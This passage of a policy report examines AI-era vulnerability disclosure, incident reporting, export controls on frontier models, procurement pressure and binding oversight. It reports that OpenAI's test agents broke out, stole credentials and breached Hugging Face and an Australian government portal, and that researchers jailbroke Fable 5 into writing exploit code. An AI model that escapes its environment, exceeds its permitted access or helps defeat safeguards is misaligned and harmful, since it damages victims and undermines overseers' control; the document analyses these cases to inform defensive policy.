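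Reports arrive through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform that CERT/CC's parent institute runs and that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. Sources differ on how Gold Eagle and VINCE fit together. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* places the clearinghouse inside VINCE, while ExecutiveGov reports that CISA describes it as an additional reporting channel, needed because AI finds more flaws than VINCE alone can handle. Both could be right if Gold Eagle filters large batches of AI findings. A spokesman for the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that software would analyse and rank the reports before passing them to CERT/CC, whose staff would then decide whether to start a disclosure.

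The bank with one confirmed flaw would therefore probably report it through VINCE. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) notes that CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure". If the bank discovered that someone was already using the flaw to attack it, it would have to report the attack separately, because Gold Eagle does not handle active incidents.

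### Can it cope with the volume?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC does not have the money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months. A rough calculation supports her. Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 open-source flaws by early November. If an analyst needed four hours for each, checking them all would take about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for eleven people. Software can reduce that work, but other developers' models are finding flaws too.

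Gold Eagle also has little control over who scans what. Researchers around the world will keep examining whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers. Moussouris thinks a more realistic goal is to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

A large store of unpatched flaws would also attract spies and criminals. An attacker who broke into VINCE could learn about weaknesses in many makers' products at once. This is a serious objection to collecting full technical details in one place, though the clearinghouse could reduce the danger by deleting the test files once a maintainer has them.

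Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in and would rather restore CISA's staff and partnerships. Private alternatives include IBM and Red Hat's coordination project Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, and Athena, from the security company Chainguard. But security companies have an interest in a smaller government role, and several private hubs may recreate the problem of duplicate reports. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says he and the other organisers hope to work with the government.

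Lorenc also makes the best case for Gold Eagle, which is that the government can tell people which flaws matter and what to do about them. Officials may know things that the two volunteers in the example don't, such as that a foreign intelligence service is interested in water companies, or that a little-known library runs in hundreds of power stations. If the volunteers have 40 reports waiting, one reliable message about which to fix first could help them more than another scan. CISA already publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, and Gold Eagle could give similar advice before the first attack.

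Even with advice about priorities, someone must still write the patches, and most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported still have no known patch. Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now so that outsiders can later tell whether the clearinghouse helped. Monthly counts of reports, duplicates and patches would be enough and would reveal nothing useful to attackers.

### Why a bank might keep a flaw to itself

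About two days after the launch, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The danger comes mainly from having a record of what the bank knew and when.

If the bank reports the flaw on 1 March and criminals use it to steal customer data on 1 June, the customers' lawyers will ask what the bank did in between, and an examiner could ask the same. The bank may have a good answer, since it was waiting for the maintainers, but its report makes it harder to say it didn't know about the flaw. New York's financial regulator has advised the firms it supervises to consider whether they need to find and fix flaws faster, as Wiley Rein notes, so a slow response may look worse now than it did a few years ago.

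A software vendor has more to lose, because the report concerns its own product. Customers may demand compensation or cancel orders. Either company may also break a contract by sharing another firm's confidential code, or weaken its claim that discussions with its lawyers are privileged.

At the end of July, the administration had not explained how it would protect submissions to the clearinghouse or whether regulators could use them, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A bank's lawyers could reasonably have advised it to report a flaw only to the maintainers. The government would then lose the information it needs to set priorities.

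### What the 2015 Act protects

The main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015 (not to be confused with the agency). It protects companies that voluntarily share defensive measures, such as patches, and "cyber threat indicators", which include security vulnerabilities. A senior official told The Record that the Act makes Gold Eagle possible, so the administration apparently expects the Act to cover the reports.

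A company that follows the Act's rules, including one on removing irrelevant personal data, gets several protections:

- Nobody can successfully sue it for the act of sharing.
- Federal and state agencies generally may not use what it shared to take enforcement action against it.
- Sharing does not waive legal privilege, and the public cannot obtain the information through freedom-of-information requests.
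- Exchanging threat information with competitors for cybersecurity purposes does not break federal antitrust law.

These protections have limits. The Act protects the report but does not excuse the bank from fixing the flaw, so customers can still sue over a later breach. An examiner who finds the same weakness during an ordinary inspection can also act on it. For reports to the federal government, the protection against lawsuits mostly depends on using a process run by Homeland Security. An email to a Treasury contact might not qualify, and because the Treasury leads Gold Eagle, a lawyer would want written confirmation that Gold Eagle's intake system does.

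The antitrust exemption is also narrow. It covers sharing the technical details of a flaw, but not price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanging customer lists or competitive plans. Two cloud providers could therefore warn each other about the faulty library, but the exemption would not cover them if they agreed to refuse the same customer or pooled customer lists to add up training runs.

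The Act is in force only until 11 December 2026. It originally ran to 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods and let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a provision in the House defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, define AI in the law and cover AI used strictly for cybersecurity. Thirty-five business associations support the provision. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) lists banks and utilities among the industries asking for the extension.

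The obstacle to a long-term renewal is political. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the Act lapses again, information that companies have already shared keeps its protection, so a bank that reports on 10 December would be covered but one that reports on 12 December would not. The federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, so lawyers would probably worry more about losing protection against lawsuits than about antitrust.

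### Mandatory reporting in Europe and the United States

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected hardware to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, which the EU had previously only encouraged. The closest American equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022 but which has no effect on companies until CISA issues the final rule.

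| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | US CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers of software and connected hardware sold in the EU | Critical infrastructure organisations, about 316,000 under the 2024 proposal |
| What they report | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments |
| First deadline | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
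| Later reports | Fuller report within 72 hours of becoming aware, then a final one | Updates when there is new information |
| Recipient | A national response team, which informs others | CISA |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Subpoenas, then the courts |
| Status | In force | Under White House review as of 11 November |

*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the European deadlines. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the 72-hour report. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* adds that manufacturers must also tell affected users. The Act covers chips and mobile apps but generally not standalone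 cloud services. Chip makers and cybersecurity companies therefore probably have duties under it, and a bank that offers its own app may too.

A manufacturer files through one website, and the first national team to receive the report passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that companies must type each report into a web form because the first version does not accept automated submissions. Manual entry is tolerable for a few exploited flaws a year, but it would not work for thousands of AI findings. The system also tells many agencies about unpatched flaws, which carries the same risk of leaks as privately warning companies. The law allows a team to delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances.

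CIRCIA is much further behind. CISA missed its statutory deadline in October 2025 and a later target in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US*. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* reports that the agency also missed its September target, sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and was still waiting for the review to finish on 11 November. The estimate of 316,000 organisations comes from CISA's 2024 proposal, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, and the final rule may change who must report. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date and describes an exception for companies that already report to another agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. Banks would benefit from such an agreement because they must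 already notify their supervisors of serious incidents within 36 hours.

Neither law would require the bank in the example to report the flaw it found, because nobody has exploited it yet and it is in someone else's software. This is probably sensible, because if every company had to report every flaw its models found, the agencies would receive far more reports than anyone could check. But it means the period in which defenders have the advantage depends entirely on voluntary sharing.

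### When the attacker is a developer's own agent

Incidents caused by AI agents pose a different problem, because the organisation that knows the most may have caused the damage without noticing.

On the weekend of 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, then stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not identify the model or its operator. It reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

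OpenAI read the disclosure and asked Hugging Face the same day whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* summarises OpenAI's account of what happened next. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on Artifactory, the software that supplied packages to its test machines, and began revoking credentials. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this the next day, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

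So the two companies were in contact for four days before either knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. They had not compared the right evidence. With a list of the stolen credentials or of the addresses the attackers used, they might have found out on 16 July.

Safeguards on commercial models also hindered Hugging Face, which wanted to use a frontier model to analyse the agents' recorded actions. The providers' filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. Developers that offer vetted defenders fewer restrictions should let companies get approval in advance, since a company under attack will not have time to apply.

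Ordinary disclosure worked fairly quickly for the software flaws themselves. OpenAI reported its findings to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that by 28 July JFrog had released a version whose notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. That was nine days after OpenAI identified the attack on Artifactory. But JFrog has paid staff and knew the danger was real, and the volunteers in the earlier example may have neither advantage.

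OpenAI took longer to give a full explanation. On 24 July it promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It published the report on 26 August, 37 days after recognising what had happened. OpenAI describes two earlier warning signs: agents used Artifactory to communicate with one another in May, and agents compromised it in early July, causing an outage.

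Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis, but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out the activity in May and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents' work. An outside reviewer would have had good reason to examine both.

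### What a duty to notify would have changed

A law requiring developers to notify victims within 72 hours of learning that their agents had broken in would have changed almost nothing in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI told Hugging Face as soon as it linked the attack to its agents. Notice came about ten days after the attack began because the attack had gone undetected, and a deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware doesn't speed up detection.

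OpenAI learned in August that its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have brought the warning forward by a week if OpenAI found out on the last day of August, and by more than five weeks if it found out on the first. Five weeks is enough time to check records, replace credentials and look for other intruders who might have used the same route.

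CIRCIA will require the organisation that suffers an incident to tell CISA, but a victim that hasn't noticed a break-in can't report it. The law does not require a company whose agent causes an incident to tell the victim, let alone a foreign government. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. But it counts loss of control over a model only if that causes death or injury, so it would probably not have covered either case.

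A useful rule would therefore require the developer to notify both the victim and an agency once it has good reason to suspect a break-in. The duty should begin at suspicion because a company can spend weeks confirming details before it admits to "knowing" anything. Developers would sometimes send false alarms, but checking one takes the recipient a few hours. An early notice needs to contain only the time, the addresses involved and a contact.

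Such a rule would work only if developers also kept good records and monitored them. OpenAI had signs of trouble in Artifactory before the attack, but by its own timeline it did not identify the attack on that software until 19 July.

### Which existing body could carry the warning?

Banks have the most developed channel. FS-ISAC dates from 1999 and has thousands of member firms in many countries. Members can submit warnings anonymously, which makes reporting less embarrassing, and labels show how widely recipients may share each warning. If the bank in the example saw attacks on the faulty library, FS-ISAC could warn other banks within hours. But it could not write the patch, and the library's maintainers would not normally be members.

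AI developers can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, so the three largest cloud providers are all members. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help if an attacker split its requests among several models. But the forum's early members did not include Hugging Face, any bank or any government agency, so it was poorly suited to warning victims when a developer's agents caused harm.

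| Channel | Main participants | Best suited to | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Financial firms | Warning banks about attacks | Most software maintainers and AI victims |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Comparing misuse across models | Victims and most critical infrastructure |
| Gold Eagle and VINCE | Agencies, researchers, software makers | Flaws that need a patch | Active incidents |
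| Proposed AI-ISAC | Critical infrastructure, with a federal lead | Threats that cross sectors | Depends on its membership and rules |

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-specific body, the AI-ISAC, which Homeland Security would lead, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It would be most useful for matching a victim's evidence with developers' logs, the task that failed in July. A victim could submit the addresses, stolen credentials and times from an attack, and every developer would search its records and answer within a day. Developers would not have to show one another their customers' requests, so most of the sensitive information would stay private.

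An AI-ISAC of this kind would need people on call at weekends, since the Hugging Face attack began on a Saturday and the agents took control of multiple clusters in under 13 hours. It would also have to accept reports from non-member companies, because an agent that leaves its test environment can end up almost anywhere.

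## How could voluntary cooperation become binding?

No federal law requires an American developer to submit a model for review, and Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no licensing requirement. Two days after Trump signed it, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) pointed out that the order does not specify what might happen to a company that chooses not to participate, which leaves agencies room to devise incentives. Eight days later, the Commerce Department used an existing power in a way that showed every developer the possible consequences of staying on bad terms with the government.

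### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one.

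The government learned of Amazon's report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

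Anthropic later tested how dangerous the finding was. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and eight of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the order took away. But Anthropic ran the test in its own defence, and the government has published no analysis to compare with it. Officials complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

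On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also interrupted more harmless programming work. It had also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, prompt warning of serious ways around its safeguards, computing power for government research, and participation in the vulnerability clearinghouse. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the company made these promises while the government was keeping Anthropic's best products off the market, so they were voluntary only in a limited sense.

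Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said at a House hearing in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026). Officials can also get results by asking. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

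### Was it lawful?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, usually to restrict dealings with specific customers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world. Greenberg Traurig describe it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

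Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users from specified countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to people from everywhere and did not explain what military-intelligence use he had in mind. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

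Neither settles whether answering a question counts as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A Fable 5 user receives answers and never sees the model's parameters. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on huge numbers of these answers, a method known as distillation. The essay's counterargument is that the rule on these "deemed exports" excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The analogy is good and makes Commerce's position look weak. The November rule on remote access to chips raises a similar doubt about whether a service can be an export.

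In practice the weakness hardly mattered. Anthropic complied the same evening, because a company that ignores such a letter risks prosecution while the courts decide. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and a week later the controls were no longer in force. Kessler also testified that these letters do not require the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that licence applications get.

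Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic's objection was narrower. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

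### What the order did to cloud platforms and their customers

Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also lost the models from their cloud platforms. When the controls ended, Anthropic gave a date for Fable 5's return to its own services but promised only to restore access on the three cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". Companies that had bought the model through a cloud provider therefore had to expect a longer wait.

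The Commerce order also hurt defenders, because it took the model away from organisations that were already using it to find flaws. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order meant to get such models to trusted partners. American organisations were the first to regain access, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating for the rest, including partners abroad.

Better customer checks, like those proposed for cloud providers, would not have solved the problem, because whether Lutnick's letter applied depended on the nationality of each person typing a request. To keep serving Americans, a provider would have needed identity documents from every employee of every customer.

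The episode also shows a problem with relying on suppliers for information. A finding by Amazon, a cloud provider, led within days to compulsory action against the developer Anthropic, but no rule governed what evidence Amazon had to show or whether Anthropic could respond first. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this and told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the Commerce Department had evaluated the risk, and that its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments.

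### Pressure through government purchasing

By June Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. It held a $200 million contract and had been the first frontier developer to put models on classified networks. It refused to let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". On 3 March Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. His department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

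Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the results differ. The first law concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under that law, because openly enforcing a contract term in good faith is neither sabotage nor subversion. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product.

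On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile words around it, since otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike. The majority's reading is in force, though Henderson's is the more natural reading of the sentence.

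Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes such petitions as generally unlikely to succeed but gives this one a better chance than most. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, is more confident, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government filed its opposition on 18 November.

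The designation restricts the Pentagon's contractors, who may not use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of" a contract. It is unclear whether that includes, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude, so some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. The designation does not exclude Anthropic from the entire federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

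Cloud providers and security companies also have reason to worry about the ruling. Both law-firm summaries warn that it could apply to a provider that would cut off service over an unpaid bill, and National Law Review warns that it could also apply to any developer that can push software updates. That describes nearly every company that sells technology to the Pentagon. In this dispute, the government was punishing a supplier for having too many restrictions, and model review was not at issue. But a department with this power could also pressure a supplier to join a testing programme.

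Governments can also use their purchasing power less confrontationally, by publishing conditions of sale. Cloud providers that want to sell to federal agencies generally go through FedRAMP, a security authorisation programme that began in 2011. No law makes them join, but they lose that business if they don't. Arnold & Porter expect that standards developed under the voluntary AI framework may become purchasing requirements in the same way.

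### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia is the only signatory known mainly as a chip maker, and Google is the only one that is among the three largest cloud providers. No bank or cybersecurity company signed.

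The commitments are for companies that train and deploy frontier models, and they come in four layers:

1. Internal controls watch a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into systems it should leave alone.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes what they reveal.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
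4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these and makes sure problems get fixed.

Large companies already organise their financial controls this way. Mascellino's account doesn't cover selling chips or renting out computing power, so Nvidia seems to have taken on duties for the models it builds but not for the hardware it sells.

The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, according to the White House's account in CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have the board committee meet.

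The order of these steps is odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to check. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, and apparently writes the standards itself. In financial auditing, outside bodies set the accounting rules and inspect the auditors, and investors have learned from their losses why that is necessary.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. A company that misses a date therefore doesn't directly break any rule. But US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission has long used that law against firms that break public promises. It settled with Facebook in 2012 over broken privacy promises and fined it $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement. A developer that advertised an outside audit and never held one would run a similar risk.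 Investors can also sue over false statements, which matters to Anthropic because it has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. If Congress or an agency does so, it will probably start from whatever standards the companies have written by then.

### Contracts that work like laws

Private companies can impose duties faster than legislatures can. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic admitted that this requirement hurt its relationships with customers. A bank that normally insists that providers keep no record of its requests had to accept the term or do without the model.

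Payment cards show how widely such terms can spread. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require shops to follow a common security standard, PCI DSS. The banks that process card payments pass this duty on to shops through contracts, and a shop that ignores it can face charges or lose the ability to take cards. In 2009 Nevada wrote this privately drafted standard into state law.

An AI standard could follow the same path. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The score depends on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easy the jailbreak is to find. Cloud providers could write the scale into their hosting contracts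 and require a developer to fix a high-scoring jailbreak within a day. Commerce could also use the scale to decide when to step in. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on added capability.

But contracts bind only those who sign them, and a large customer can often negotiate a term away. A cloud provider also has little commercial reason to refuse to host a popular model.

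### State and European law

American states and the European Union have passed the binding laws on frontier models. The thresholds below are measured in training compute, as in the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run.

| | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act (applies from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | A model trained with over 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
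| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | The same compute and revenue thresholds | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California, SB 813 (as proposed in 2025) | Developers that choose private certification | The developer's own application | None for staying out; certified developers would gain protection in some lawsuits |
| California, AB 1405 (as proposed in 2025) | Auditors of AI systems | Carrying out certain audits | The public could report misconduct to a state agency |
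| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Companies that put such models on the EU market | Any general-purpose model, with extra duties presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these gives a cloud provider, chip maker or bank a duty just for supplying or using a frontier model. Google falls under them because it also trains models. AB 1405 comes closest to covering one of the four groups, since a cybersecurity company that audits AI systems might have to register.

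California came close to regulating suppliers in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records about them, and be able to shut their work down. It would also have required developers to hire outside auditors every year. When legislators tried again in 2025 with SB 53, they left out the duties on cluster operators. A draft of that bill required outside audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not.

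The European law goes furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The last power resembles what Lutnick did in June, except that a published statute sets out the grounds and procedure. Cybersecurity companies could also gain an official role in Europe as appointed experts.

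A voluntary code accompanies the European rules. Developers that sign it commit, among other things, to having independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Developers that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply with the Act in another way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, so they had accepted a form of outside evaluation in Europe a year before they did so at the White House.

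The Act places only limited duties on suppliers. A company that provides tools, services or components for a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness, must agree in writing to give the system's maker the information and technical access it needs to comply. This could apply to a cloud service, but the requirement helps the maker meet its own duties and doesn't give regulators information about a frontier model's ability to break into computers.

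State laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so a company deciding how much to spend on complying with New York's act cannot be sure how long the act will last.

### What Congress could do

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make model review compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release, and developers that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill covers developers but not their suppliers. Like the chip bills, it lapses in January if Congress hasn't passed it.

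In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that did cover suppliers. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would have to vet their customers and report large purchases to a federal oversight body. Congress never enacted it. The November rule on remote access now serves part of the same purpose, but only for certain foreign customers.

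The electricity industry offers a precedent for turning voluntary standards into law. American grid companies used to follow reliability standards voluntarily. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005. The industry's standards body continued to write them, a federal regulator approved them, and violators could be fined up to $1 million a day. Congress could do the same with the standards that developers and cloud providers are writing now, ideally before a comparable failure in AI security.

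### Should infrastructure firms have legal duties?

The argument for a statute is strongest for cloud providers. A provider that asks customers awkward questions may lose them to one that doesn't, and a rule covering all providers would remove that disadvantage. Several providers may also hold evidence about the same customer, and they have good legal reasons not to pool it unless a law requires them to. And the developers and suppliers that volunteer are likely to be the ones officials worry about least.

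A law would also benefit suppliers and developers, because it could specify which office a cloud provider should tell about a dangerous finding, what evidence it must attach and how quickly the developer may respond. No such rules existed in June. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained in August that the United States still had no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models, and that a voluntary framework for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies, as The Standard reported.

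Supporters of the voluntary approach can point out that laws in this field quickly become outdated. A duty triggered by 10^26 FLOP would miss nearly all misuse of a finished model, and Congress might take years to correct it. Companies also speak more freely when regulators can't use their words against them, which is why a bank's lawyers might already hesitate before reporting a flaw. And a duty to report is useful only if officials can read the reports. In September developers still didn't know whom in the government to approach, which is a reason to doubt that officials could handle mandatory filings from hundreds of data centres.

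Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He may be right in general, but it was an odd argument from an official whose department had just used a letter to take two products off the market. Companies already face compulsion, so a statute would mostly change how much warning they get and whether they can contest it.

The objections are strongest against broad duties to monitor customers and much weaker against a few narrow duties. A law could require cloud providers to keep usage records for a fixed period and hand them over when an agency gives specific grounds. It could also require commercial testers to report a faulty test to both the government and their client. Neither duty would depend on a compute threshold or require a provider to read its customers' files.

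## Can firms with a stake in AI developers help judge their models?

A cloud provider that holds evidence about a developer may also own part of that developer. Most of the large companies that could advise the government on frontier models have invested in a developer, supply one or compete with one, and some do all three.

### Shares in the developers

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it had to disclose its large shareholders. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's holding at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. At the final price of $83 a share, those holdings were worth roughly $160 billion and $150 billion. These shares carry no votes. Amazon also has notes that would raise its holding to 23.8% if fully converted, but an ownership cap prevents that for now.

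The Associated Press's *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026) puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%, or $135 billion, after OpenAI restructured in 2025. The stake had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

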